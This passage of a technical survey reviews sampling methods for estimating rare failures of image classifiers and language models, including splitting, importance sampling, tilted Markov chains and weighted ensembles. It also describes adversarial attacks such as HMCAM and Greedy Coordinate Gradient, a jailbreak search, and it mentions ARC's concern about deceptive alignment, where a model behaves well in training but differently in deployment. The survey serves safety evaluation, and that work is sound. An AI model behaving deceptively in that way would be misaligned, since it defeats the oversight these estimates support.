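With plain Monte Carlo sampling, a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ takes about 100 million draws to produce a single failure. Multilevel splitting, which Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described in 1951 for a problem in particle physics, replaces the rare event with a series of common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted a later version that chooses its own thresholds:

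1. Draw $N$ inputs uniformly from the cube and compute their scores.
2. Set the threshold at the score that the best tenth of the inputs reach, or at zero if that is lower.
3. Record the share of inputs at or above the threshold and discard the rest.
4. Copy survivors at random until there are $N$ inputs again.
5. Move each input $M$ times by Metropolis-Hastings, so that the copies spread out.
6. Return to step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

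The moves in step 5 target the uniform distribution over the part of the cube where the score is above the current threshold, so the chain accepts a small symmetric step whenever it stays inside the cube and keeps the score above the threshold. The recorded shares directly measure the volume above each threshold, which GEVMCMC's acceptance rule does not account for.

Take $N=10{,}000$ and a true failure probability of $10^{-8}$. The first threshold might be a score of −12, which 1,000 of the inputs reach. After the copying and moving, all 10,000 inputs lie in the top tenth of the cube. The next threshold, perhaps −10, again keeps 1,000, and these lie in the top hundredth. At the eighth stage the threshold reaches zero, 1,000 of the inputs are failures, and the estimate is

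$$0.1^8=10^{-8}.$$

If every refresh produced independent inputs, each stage would add a relative variance of $0.9/(0.1\times10{,}000)=0.0009$, so eight stages would give a relative standard error of about 8.5 per cent. Plain sampling needs 14 billion runs of the network for the same precision. With $M=1{,}000$, the seven refreshes between stages need 70 million, about 200 times fewer.

If a network cannot fail inside the cube, the algorithm would run forever, with its thresholds rising towards a maximum below zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it and report zero once the running product drops below a chosen limit. A positive estimate always comes with failing inputs that anyone can check, but an estimate of zero may mean that there are no failures, that they are rarer than the limit, or that the chains missed them.

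### Tests against plain sampling

Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling on four problems. The first was a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The other three were image classifiers, which they tested with random changes of several sizes.

| Problem | Inputs per stage | Draws, plain sampling | Time, plain sampling | Time, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
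| Car collisions, 6 inputs | 10,000 | 10 billion | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, two hidden layers of 256 units | 10,000 | 5 billion | about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet with 2 million weights | 300 | 5 million | about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

For the collision problem, a formal verifier had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could fail and 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, while plain sampling missed the eight rarest failures. On the images, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. But five billion draws are too few to check a probability much below $10^{-9}$, so for the rarest failures the main evidence is that the estimates stopped changing as $M$ increased.

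The number of moves mattered more in higher dimensions and for rarer failures. On MNIST, 250 moves per stage gave acceptable estimates and 1,000 gave accurate ones. CIFAR-10 has about four times as many dimensions and needed more moves for similar accuracy, so the tests used up to 2,000. Varying $N$ between 1,000 and 100,000 on the collision problem made no visible difference.

Keeping half of the inputs at each stage instead of a tenth reduces the variance in theory, but in practice it biased the estimates unless $M$ was large. A probability of $10^{-8}$ then takes 27 stages instead of eight, so errors from imperfect mixing can build up over more stages. The error bars from 30 runs were almost too small to see, but close agreement between runs doesn't rule out slow mixing.

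### Discarding one input at a time

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turned splitting into a pass-or-fail test. At each step, its last-particle method discards only the input with the lowest score and makes that score the new threshold. It then copies a surviving input and moves the copy $t$ times to replace the discarded one. The user chooses a critical probability $p_c$, and the network passes if the threshold is still below zero after $m$ replacements.

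A theorem from 2011 supplies the right $m$. Let $L_k$ be the threshold after $k$ discards. If every replacement is an independent draw from above the threshold, then

$$-\ln\Pr\bigl(s(X)>L_k\bigr)=\frac{E_1+\dots+E_k}{N},$$

where the $E_j$ are independent exponential variables with mean 1. The distribution of the sum is known exactly, whatever the network. With two inputs, a critical probability of $10^{-10}$ and an allowed error of 1 per cent, it gives $m=64$. At 40 moves per replacement, the test needs about 2,600 runs of the network. A network whose failure probability exceeds $10^{-10}$ then passes at most 1 per cent of the time.

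This guarantee requires independent replacements, and Tit and colleagues prove it only in the limit as $t$ grows. Forty moves in 784 dimensions are far from that limit. With two inputs, the test also has only one survivor to copy, so after the first step both inputs descend from the same random draw. If that draw starts on a low peak, the test can reach a higher one only through the moves.

Tit and colleagues ran their sampling test at $p_c=10^{-50}$ on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. They checked five properties of each network and compared the results with those of an exact verifier. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe, but it also passed nine of the 112 that the verifier had found unsafe.

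Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical probability that was still too high. This seems unlikely for networks with five inputs, because a region that holds $10^{-50}$ of a five-dimensional volume has an average width of $10^{-10}$ of the range in each direction, which is finer than 32-bit arithmetic can normally resolve. Chains that got stuck away from the failures seem a likelier cause. Ten repeated runs gave identical decisions, so repetition did not reveal the errors.

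The method appeals for larger networks because it is fast. On ImageNet classifiers with a critical probability of $10^{-15}$, it used an average of 1,000 to 1,550 runs per image. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, it passed 85 per cent of images in about a second each, while a fast verifier called DeepPoly proved 22 per cent safe in about nine seconds each. DeepPoly fails to verify many images that are safe, so the share of images with no adversarial input probably lies between the two figures.

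Two inputs give a poor estimate of the probability, though they may be enough for a verdict. Each discard halves the estimate, and when the true value is $10^{-8}$ there are about 37 discards on average, so a typical run returns about $10^{-11}$. The average over many runs would still be correct, because a few runs return much larger values.

### Gradient-informed splitting

Splitting and the last-particle method use only the network's outputs, although backpropagation also supplies gradients cheaply. A hard threshold gives a gradient nothing to follow, because the target density is flat above it and zero below. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, replaced the thresholds with a smoother family of targets:

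$$\pi_\beta(x)=\frac{e^{-\beta V(x)}\,\pi_0(x)}{Z_\beta},\qquad V(x)=\max\{0,-s(x)\}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the noise distribution, and $V$ is zero for a failing input and grows as the network becomes safer. At $\beta=0$ the target is ordinary noise and $Z_0=1$. As $\beta$ grows, safe inputs lose their weight, and $Z_\beta$ approaches the failure probability. Each stage raises $\beta$ a little and estimates

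$$\frac{Z_{\beta'}}{Z_\beta}=\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}\left[e^{-(\beta'-\beta)V(X)}\right]$$

from the current inputs. The product of these ratios takes the place of the product of shares.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves the inputs between stages. It treats an input as a puck sliding without friction over a landscape that is low where the target density is high. The puck gets a random push and slides for several steps, steered by the slope, and its final position is the candidate for the new input. Its total energy hardly changes, so the acceptance test usually accepts the candidate even when it is far from the starting point. With a single step per push, the method becomes a Langevin chain.

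On an MNIST network with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, the gradient version came close to the reference value with 10 moves per stage. Webb and colleagues' method needed at least 500, and its estimates were much too low with fewer. On one ImageNet photograph classified by ResNet18, their method returned zero even with many inputs and moves, while the gradient version produced estimates. The reference values came from long runs of the gradient version, but on MNIST all the methods approached the same value. On a linear test problem, the gradient version's advantage disappeared with enough computation at a probability of $10^{-6}$ but remained clear at $10^{-12}$.

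Tit and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased (its average is correct) and consistent (it converges to the true value as the number of inputs grows). An unbiased estimator can still be wrong in nearly every run. One that returns zero 99 times and $10^{-6}$ the hundredth time has the right average for a probability of $10^{-8}$. Tit and colleagues interpret the low estimates in their experiments as a sign of high variance with occasional large values. Someone who runs such an estimator only once may therefore conclude that failures are rarer than they are.

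### Many adversarial inputs in one run

*A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* uses the same physical analogy to attack a network. Its attack, HMCAM, uses a running average of past gradients as momentum, takes smaller steps in pixels where the gradients have been large, and moves the image back into the allowed region after every step. It accepts or rejects the result at the end of each trajectory, then starts another. It returns the whole sequence of images, whereas PGD keeps one image per start.

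The main comparison used CIFAR10 images, changes of at most 2/255 per pixel and 100 gradient steps per attack. The following table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns are for images made by attacking a ResNeXt network and then tested on other networks.

| Attack | VGG16, attacked directly | ResNeXt to DenseNet121 | ResNeXt to an adversarially trained ResNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|
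| PGD | 80.55 | 69.13 | 6.55 |
| PGD with momentum | 83.64 | 76.55 | 10.11 |
| HMCAM, one trajectory of 100 steps | 86.76 | 77.09 | 13.48 |
| HMCAM, two trajectories of 50 steps | 93.29 | 78.37 | 14.11 |

All the iterative attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time when run directly against the other three ordinary networks, and PGD with momentum slightly beat HMCAM on each. HMCAM's clearest advantage was in transfer to other networks. Most of that gain appeared with just one trajectory, which involves no accepting or rejecting, so the momentum and step sizes probably contributed more than the sampling.

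HMCAM's advantage over PGD also shrank with more steps. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet network that used the winning defence of a 2018 competition, HMCAM succeeded 14.69 per cent of the time after 10 steps, and PGD 4.93 per cent. After 100 steps, the rates were 31.52 and 27.65 per cent.

The published HMCAM algorithm is not a correct sampler. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs a new random momentum for each trajectory, but HMCAM always starts with zero momentum, so the path from a given image is fixed. After a rejection, it would propose the same candidate again. The changing step sizes and the projection back into the allowed region also break the reversibility that the acceptance rule assumes. The images it finds are real adversarial inputs, but the frequency with which it visits a kind of image does not measure how common that kind is.

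### Counting the inputs at each output

A third use of sampling estimates how much of the input space produces each output. Liu and colleagues adapted the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists use to count the states of a system at each energy. The algorithm divides the output range into bins and keeps a running estimate $S$ of the logarithm of the number of inputs in each. It accepts a move from $x$ to $x'$ with probability

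$$\min\left\{1,\;e^{S(x)-S(x')}\,\frac{q(x',x)}{q(x,x')}\right\},$$

where $S(x)$ is the estimate for the bin that contains the output at $x$. After every step it adds a small amount to the estimate for the current bin. Crowded bins therefore become steadily less attractive, and the chain moves on to rarer outputs. Once it has visited all the bins about equally often, the algorithm halves the added amount and continues. At the end, differences in $S$ between bins estimate the logarithms of the volume ratios.

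The original algorithm proposes random pixel changes, which almost never produce the structure that a rare output requires. Liu and colleagues used gradients to choose which pixels to change. On 5-by-5-pixel binary images, their result almost exactly matched a count of all 33.6 million possible images. On full-size MNIST digits, the original algorithm took around ten days to run 60 million steps and covered only outputs from about −55 to −53. The gradient version covered outputs from −55 to 18 within two rounds.

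The 0-or-1 classifier from the earlier volume estimates was 97.8 per cent accurate, and a high output meant a confident 1. Real digits had outputs between about −20 and 12. Liu and colleagues sampled 200 images from each five-unit range of outputs, inspected the groups at both ends and found no recognisable digits. Images with higher outputs increasingly had black backgrounds, as MNIST digits do, so the network may have relied heavily on the background.

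This fits the earlier concern that a search over the whole input space mostly finds noise. Even among images that produce outputs typical of real digits, unrecognisable ones vastly outnumber recognisable ones. Liu and colleagues do not prove that the combined algorithm converges, and their run on a larger ResNet-18 had not finished converging.

### What each method returns

| Method | Result | What it relies on |
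|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | A failure probability, with failing inputs if it finds any | A noise distribution, and good mixing at every stage |
| Last-particle method | A verdict at a chosen probability | The same, with very few inputs to cover separate peaks |
| Gradient-informed splitting | A failure probability | The same, and informative gradients |
| HMCAM | A sequence of adversarial images | Informative gradients |
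| Gradient-based Wang-Landau | The relative volume of inputs at each output | A bounded input space, and enough time to reach every output |

None of them estimates a maximum. Splitting could come closer to one by continuing past a score of zero, since each further stage finds a level that only a tenth as many inputs exceed as the level before. Splitting reaches these levels with actual inputs instead of extrapolating to them as a tail fit does.

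For the earlier linear loss in 784 dimensions, reaching half of the true maximum would take about 140 stages of 0.1, and reaching 90 per cent would take about 680. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 moves per input at each stage, 680 stages would require nearly 7 billion evaluations of the network. That is feasible for a small network and would reach much higher losses than block maxima of random draws can, but a gradient attack finds the maximum of the same loss in a few steps.

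### Chance failures and deliberate attacks

Supporters of estimating failure probabilities argue that perfect robustness is rarely achievable and that most applications tolerate some risk. A worst-case search reports a failure whether one in ten random changes to an image causes it or only one in $10^{50}$ does. For a camera with sensor noise, that difference may determine whether the system is fit for use.

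Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary. With the linear loss, a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ puts the failure level 5.6 standard deviations above the average, but the worst change in 784 dimensions takes the loss 48.5 standard deviations above it. An attacker who knows the gradient therefore needs less than 12 per cent of the allowed change per pixel to cause a failure, or less than 1 per cent for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

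This gap remains even at extremely small probabilities. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues treated anything below $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, as negligible. For the linear loss in 784 dimensions, an attacker would need only about 44 per cent of the allowed change to reach the loss that random sampling exceeds with that probability. Real networks are not linear over the whole cube, but Tit and colleagues cite theory and experiments with the same scaling, in which the ratio of adversarial to random noise needed for an error shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$.

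A small failure probability protects a model only against attackers who can do no better than guess at random. The last-particle test at $10^{-15}$ took under 1,600 runs per image and used no gradients. An attacker who can read the model's scores can run the same search and keep any failing input it finds.

How often random failures occur also depends on the number of trials. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and each fails independently with probability $10^{-8}$, failures are about 116 days apart on average. A fleet of 1,000 such cameras has one about every three hours. The failure probability applies only to the assumed noise, and uniform changes within a cube are a crude model of rain, glare or a dirty lens.

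If no input in the region causes a failure, the failure probability is zero for every noise distribution on that region, but a tiny probability does not rule out a failing input. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in training results when it compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven image datasets. Adversarial training usually improved both worst-case robustness and failure probability, and in most cases it did better on both than methods designed to lower the failure probability. Those methods kept higher accuracy on ordinary images but lost some worst-case robustness.

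That accuracy is the best argument for training against random changes alone. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise in which a model must withstand most changes, not all, which takes much less computation than adversarial training. The compromise makes sense unless someone might choose inputs to cause harm. In that case, an evaluator needs a strong attack or a proof of robustness, and a failure probability can only supplement them.

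### From images to language models

Splitting needs small random moves, and text has no obvious equivalent of changing a pixel slightly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore made these moves inside the model, on the activation vectors just before the output layer. They estimated the probability that a chosen token gets the highest logit on a random input, for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Their score is the chosen token's logit minus the highest other logit.

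The distribution of these vectors is unknown, so Parulekar and Liu fitted one, which brought back the problem of modelling a tail. Heavy-tailed Student t distributions worked much better than normal ones, which had about five times the error in the median case with matched settings. For some tokens, the estimates were still far too low. They traced these errors to the tail of the fitted distribution, not to poor mixing. Splitting is unbiased only for the distribution it samples, so more moves would not have corrected them.

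They compared the estimates with counts from about 4.3 billion random inputs on transformers with one, two and four layers. Searches over the text itself often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Splitting was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate did better, so it might be a reasonable choice for auditing a model for dangerous failures.

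Rare harmful answers are a harder problem than rare tokens, because splitting needs a score that ranks inputs or partial answers by how close they are to failure. An image classifier's logits provide such a score without extra computation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why nobody can simply compute the ideal score for a language model. That score is the probability that a partial answer will end in the rare event, and before the first token it is the same probability the method is trying to estimate.

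Importance sampling does not need intermediate scores. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards unsafe answers, then reweights them to estimate how often the original model would give them. This method needed about 5 per cent as many samples as plain sampling would. For some queries, harmful answers had appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, so a test that draws one answer per query would almost certainly have missed them.

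## 2024 to 2026: Markov chains that look for rare language-model behaviour

Parulekar and Liu moved activation vectors because text cannot be changed in small steps, but two other studies run their chains on the text itself. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, so each step has to replace at least one token. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) varies the prompt, so its chains can find adversarial inputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and varies the answer, so its chains find rare answers but cannot find a worse prompt.

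### A random walk over prompts

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), built the one-token test that Parulekar and Liu later reused. The aim is to estimate the share of random inputs for which a small transformer outputs one particular token $t$. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so only the input is random. The test covers eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, English words in random order and fragments of Python code, and models with one, two and four layers. Each input has 21 to 34 tokens, each drawn independently.

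To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution and selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method was allowed roughly 65,536 model calls per token, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once. The reference values for the rarest tokens are also imprecise. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears about four times in 4.3 billion draws, so the standard error of its estimated probability is about half the value.

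Their main sampler, Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling (MHIS), targets the distribution

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T},$$

where $p$ is the original input distribution, $M_t(x)$ is the logit of the target token and $T$ is a temperature. This is a fixed target of the kind that would have made a useful baseline for GEVMCMC. Each step of the walk changes one token:

1. Pick a position in the input at random.
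2. Compute the gradient of the target logit with respect to the token there. This gives a linear estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the logit would change if that token took its place.
3. Draw a replacement with probability proportional to $p_i(v)\,e^{g_v/T}$, where $p_i(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at that position and $g_v$ is its entry in the gradient.
4. Accept or reject the new input by the usual Metropolis-Hastings rule. The proposal is not symmetric, so the rule also needs the gradient at the new input.

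Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for text to make a chatbot answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. They ran 32 walks of 3,072 steps and discarded the first 1,024 steps of each as burn-in, which left 65,536 samples. With about 30 positions, each received only about 100 proposals per walk. They reported no convergence check. They chose the temperature separately for each model and distribution, using more common tokens.

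The chain visits inputs that produce $t$ far too often, so each one needs the importance weight $p(x)/q(x)$. The constant in $q$ is unknown, but the same samples provide an estimate of it, and the final formula is

$$\hat P=\frac{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}\,\mathbf 1[x_j\text{ produces }t]}{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}}.$$

Suppose a million inputs are equally likely and ten of them produce the target token, with a logit of 10 for those ten and 0 for all the others. At $T=1$, a chain that mixes well spends 18 per cent of its time on the ten. The estimator gives each visit to one of them only $e^{-10}$ times the weight of a visit to any other input, which brings the estimate back to ten in a million. Plain sampling with 65,536 draws would miss all ten about half the time. The formula in the paper's text is correct, but the last line of its pseudocode inverts the weight.

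The target's weakness is that a high logit for $t$ does not guarantee that the model produces $t$, because another token's logit may be higher. The margin between $t$'s logit and the highest other logit would better indicate whether the model produces $t$. Webb and colleagues used this kind of margin for images.

Wu and Hilton also tested independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS), a simpler sampler that does not use a Markov chain. It draws the token at each position independently, favouring tokens that raise the target logit on average. Sampling this way takes little compute but misses interactions between tokens, for instance when the logit rises only if the last two tokens match.

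### Extrapolating from activations

Both importance samplers return zero unless they sample an input that produces the token. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried two methods that don't need such an input.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the activation vector just before the output layer for 65,536 ordinary inputs. It rescales these vectors to remove correlations, then splits each into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, giving about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these that would produce $t$. For each remainder, the first parts that produce $t$ form a single interval, so sorting the first parts makes the matching ones fast to count.

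The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the output. If they contribute equally, a token with probability $10^{-8}$ takes on the order of 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If one part alone determines the output, recombination gives no benefit. The independence assumption is a more serious limit. With far more samples, QLD improved at first, then levelled off at a worse accuracy than the importance samplers had.

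The other method, Gaussian logit difference (GLD), fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit, and uses the fit to estimate how often the target logit is the highest. Of the four methods, it is the most similar to the tail-fitting methods in the earlier sections.

### How the methods ranked

The error measure is the Itakura-Saito loss, $r-\ln r-1$, where $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate. It penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero would score infinity, so Wu and Hilton passed every estimate $x$ through a formula $ax^c+b$ before scoring it. They fitted the constants to the known probabilities of the other tokens in the same distribution. GLD had its own fitted formula.

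| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Markov chain did best on the two larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in them. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, so even the best method gave only a rough order of magnitude. Results also varied with the inputs; on the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that give a pattern to continue but 2.19 for Spanish tokens, where ITGIS did better. The simple normal fit was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

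The fitted correction makes these results look better than an evaluator could expect in practice. Parulekar and Liu point out that it requires true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real rare failure. Their own comparison used raw estimates and a loss that stays finite at zero. In that comparison QLD, which overestimates, did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Importance sampling's advantage in the table therefore depends partly on the correction.

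### Why ARC wants such estimates

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents the one-token problem as a test bed for more serious failures, since a developer could block a single unwanted token with a filter. A deployed model may receive many more inputs than it did in training, and some may come from attackers. ARC is particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but would act differently in deployment. One proposal is to define an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it.

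Developers could also train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training. Activation extrapolation could in principle go further, because it does not need to find any bad inputs. ARC's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of the chosen one.

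This is why ARC remains more interested in activation extrapolation, even though that method did worse in the comparison. The example works because SHA-256 behaves much like a random function, but a trained network has a lot of structure. The plateau in QLD's accuracy shows how much a wrong independence assumption can distort estimates, even for a single token.

### Tilting the model's own answers

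Dorman and colleagues, physicists at the University of Nottingham, study longer answers and allow for the randomness with which a model normally chooses each token. They give each answer $x$ a numerical score $\phi(x)$ and sample from a tilted version of the model's own distribution $p$:

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

A negative $\lambda$ favours high scores and a positive one favours low scores. Suppose the score is a whole number and the model produces answers of score $k$ with probability $0.9\times10^{-k}$. A score of 6 then appears about once in 1.1 million answers. With $\lambda=-2$, it appears about once in 24, and the known factor $e^{-\lambda\phi}$ can be corrected for to recover the original rate. The tilt doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers with the same score, so the samples still show how the model typically reaches that score.

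The chain proposes new answers by a method from computational physics called transition path sampling. It cuts the current answer at a random position, keeps the text before the cut, and has the model write a new ending. In the acceptance ratio, the target contributes the probability of the new ending divided by that of the old one, and the correction for the proposal contributes the same fraction upside down. They cancel, so for answers of equal length the acceptance probability for a move from $x$ to $y$ is

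$$\min\left\{1,\;e^{-\lambda(\phi(y)-\phi(x))}\right\}.$$

The chain therefore doesn't need the model's weights or token probabilities. An outside researcher could run it through any interface that continues a partly written answer.

However, regrowing can change an answer's opening only by cutting near the start, which discards most of the text that gave the answer its extreme score. The replacement usually has an ordinary score and the chain rejects it, so openings can persist for a long time. Dorman and colleagues suggest using models that can fill in the middle of a text, but they did not test any.

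### From ten tilts to one histogram

Dorman and colleagues increased the tilt in stages, because a strong tilt applied at once would leave the chain far from its target. They used ten tilts of increasing strength towards high scores and another ten towards low scores. Each chain ran for 40,000 steps at one tilt, then continued from its last answer at the next. Together, the parallel chains produced 400,000 samples per tilt. The researchers discarded the first 10 per cent of each 40,000-step run as burn-in and removed every tilt whose Gelman-Rubin statistic was 1.1 or more, a looser limit than the now common 1.01.

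To combine the remaining samples, they used the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which treats them all as draws from one mixture. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the samples comes from tilt $\lambda_j$, a sample with score $\phi$ gets the weight

$$w(\phi)=\left[\sum_j\alpha_j\,\frac{e^{-\lambda_j\phi}}{Z(\lambda_j)}\right]^{-1}.$$

The constants $Z(\lambda_j)$ are unknown, but each must equal the average of $w(\phi)\,e^{-\lambda_j\phi}$ over the mixture. Solving these equations together gives the constants, which determine the weights. The weighted share of samples in each range of scores estimates how often the original model produces scores in that range. The resulting histogram covers both the common scores and the tail, and requires no assumption about the tail's shape.

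Neighbouring tilts must produce some of the same scores, or we cannot estimate how common one group is relative to the other. Dorman and colleagues checked this with an overlap matrix, and their schedules met the minimum overlap of 0.03 between neighbours.

### Results on TinyStories

They tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model from the TinyStories family, which researchers had trained on simple children's stories. Each answer continued the same opening about a forest animal for 100 tokens. One score was the log-probability of the answer. The other was the automated readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires:

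$$4.71\times\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}}+0.5\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-21.43.$$

A story that is very hard to read is a failure for a model trained to write for children. Dorman and colleagues capped the readability index at 15, partly because a few answers that had both an extreme index and a high probability made the chain reject almost everything else.

The comparison used roughly equal numbers of tokens for both methods. Direct sampling produced about 4.2 million answers, or 420 million tokens. The chains produced about 8 million answers but regenerated only about half of each one, for a total of just over 400 million tokens, including those in 200,000 direct samples. Direct sampling left many ranges in the tails empty. The tilted samples filled them, reached densities orders of magnitude lower, and gave much narrower 96 per cent intervals there. Tests with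 four other prompts gave similar results, except for one lower tail, where the chains did not reach as far as direct sampling.

Dorman and colleagues checked whether the chains had run long enough by comparing estimates from the first half of each run with those from the full run. Most estimates changed little, but in parts of the tails the change was nearly as large as the estimate. They concluded that these tail values were probably right to within an order of magnitude. The changes were often about as large as the half-widths of the intervals, so the intervals alone understate the uncertainty, and longer chains would probably have helped more than additional ones.

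Many of the hardest answers to read repeated one syllable dozens of times, which made very long words and so raised the index. The model gave these answers high probabilities, although nothing in its training stories resembled them. Chains with strong tilts often got stuck on such answers. Parallel tempering might free the chains, but Dorman and colleagues did not try it.

### The need for a score that rises gradually

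Readability and log-probability suit tilting because they change gradually. Many failures are yes-or-no events, which cause the same difficulty for tilting as for splitting. If all safe answers have the same score, the chain accepts every safe proposal, and the tilt has no effect until the chain reaches a failure by chance.

Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend tilting towards a smoother score that correlates with the failure, such as a count of words from a list that suggests unsafe content. But a word list may lead the chain to answers that repeat alarming words without helping anyone do harm, much as the readability index led it to repeated syllables. It would also miss dangerous instructions in harmless-sounding language. The weights remain correct for any score, but an estimate is only useful if the tilted chain reaches the failures.

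*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* independently tests the regrowing sampler on the probability that GPT-2, a model with about 120 million parameters, uses a chosen token anywhere in its answer. The true probability can be estimated precisely from ordinary answers by adding up the chance that the token first appears at each position. The chain was accurate for moderately rare tokens but recorded no hits when the probability was below about $10^{-5}$. Its budget was far smaller than in the TinyStories study, so much longer chains might have succeeded.

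The rival method in that test trains a copy of the model to produce the token more often, then reweights the copy's answers. After training on 38,400 answers per token, it needed only 128 more to estimate probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$ to within a factor of about 15 of the true value in 95 per cent of runs. It also had a more direct training signal than most harmful behaviours would provide, because the model outputs the target token's probability at every position.

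In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues try to find a better signal inside the model. They use the original model to generate many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to sort the partial answers into groups. They copy answers in sparsely filled groups, drop some from crowded ones, and adjust the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The final estimate is unbiased however they choose the groups, but a bad choice makes it very noisy.

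They first looked for toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model. For one prompt, the reference probability of a toxic story was $1.24\times10^{-5}$. Grouping by the toxicity score of the unfinished text was less efficient than plain sampling, because early text is a poor guide to how a story will end. Grouping by the model's activations first and by the score later was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. With 14,336 answers per run, the standard deviation between runs was still larger than the probability being estimated.

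### The cost for larger models

The two TinyStories histograms together took about a billion tokens, which Dorman and colleagues estimate is roughly what Google processes worldwide in a second. A large developer could afford this more easily than an outside evaluator. At $10 per million tokens, using 400 million tokens for one prompt and one score would cost $4,000.

Time may be a harder limit than money, because each step of a chain can start only after the previous one finishes. A schedule of ten tilts takes 400,000 successive steps, with about 50 new tokens in each. At 100 tokens per second, this would take more than two days, and answers of 1,000 tokens would take over three weeks. Running more chains in parallel would not reduce this time unless each chain ran for fewer steps.

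Dorman and colleagues propose, but do not test, having a smaller model write the new endings. The large model would then only compute each ending's probability, in a single pass. The acceptance rule would need to include both models' probabilities, and the chain would reject most endings if the models wrote very differently. They also suggest using a prompt that encourages the rare behaviour, or a model fine-tuned to produce it. The steered model in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* serves a similar purpose without a Markov chain, and 500 samples from it are enough to estimate probabilities of about $10^{-4}$.

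Tests on larger models have so far covered much more common failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 answers per estimate. The rarest harmful behaviour in their main results had a reference probability of 0.25 per cent, so plain sampling with the same number of answers would have found it two or three times on average. The reference probability came from 10,000 answers, about 25 of which showed the behaviour, so its standard error is about 20 per cent of its value. The new method's average estimate was within 26 per cent of the reference, which is encouraging, but the method remains untested on truly rare failures of large models.

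These compute requirements are all for a single prompt, and a deployed model receives a huge variety of prompts. Dorman and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one proposal model for many prompts. They also suggest combining careful estimates for a few prompts with methods that extrapolate to many more.

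## 2025 and 2026: forecasting the worst query from the highest observed risks

A developer might test a language model on a few thousand prompts before release and then have users send it billions. Careful sampling on a handful of prompts, as Dorman and colleagues suggest, does not show how bad the worst of the other prompts will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, treat this as an extreme-value problem. They measured how risky each test query was, fitted a tail to the ten riskiest, and extended it to predict the riskiest query in a much larger set.

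### Elicitation probabilities and a straight line

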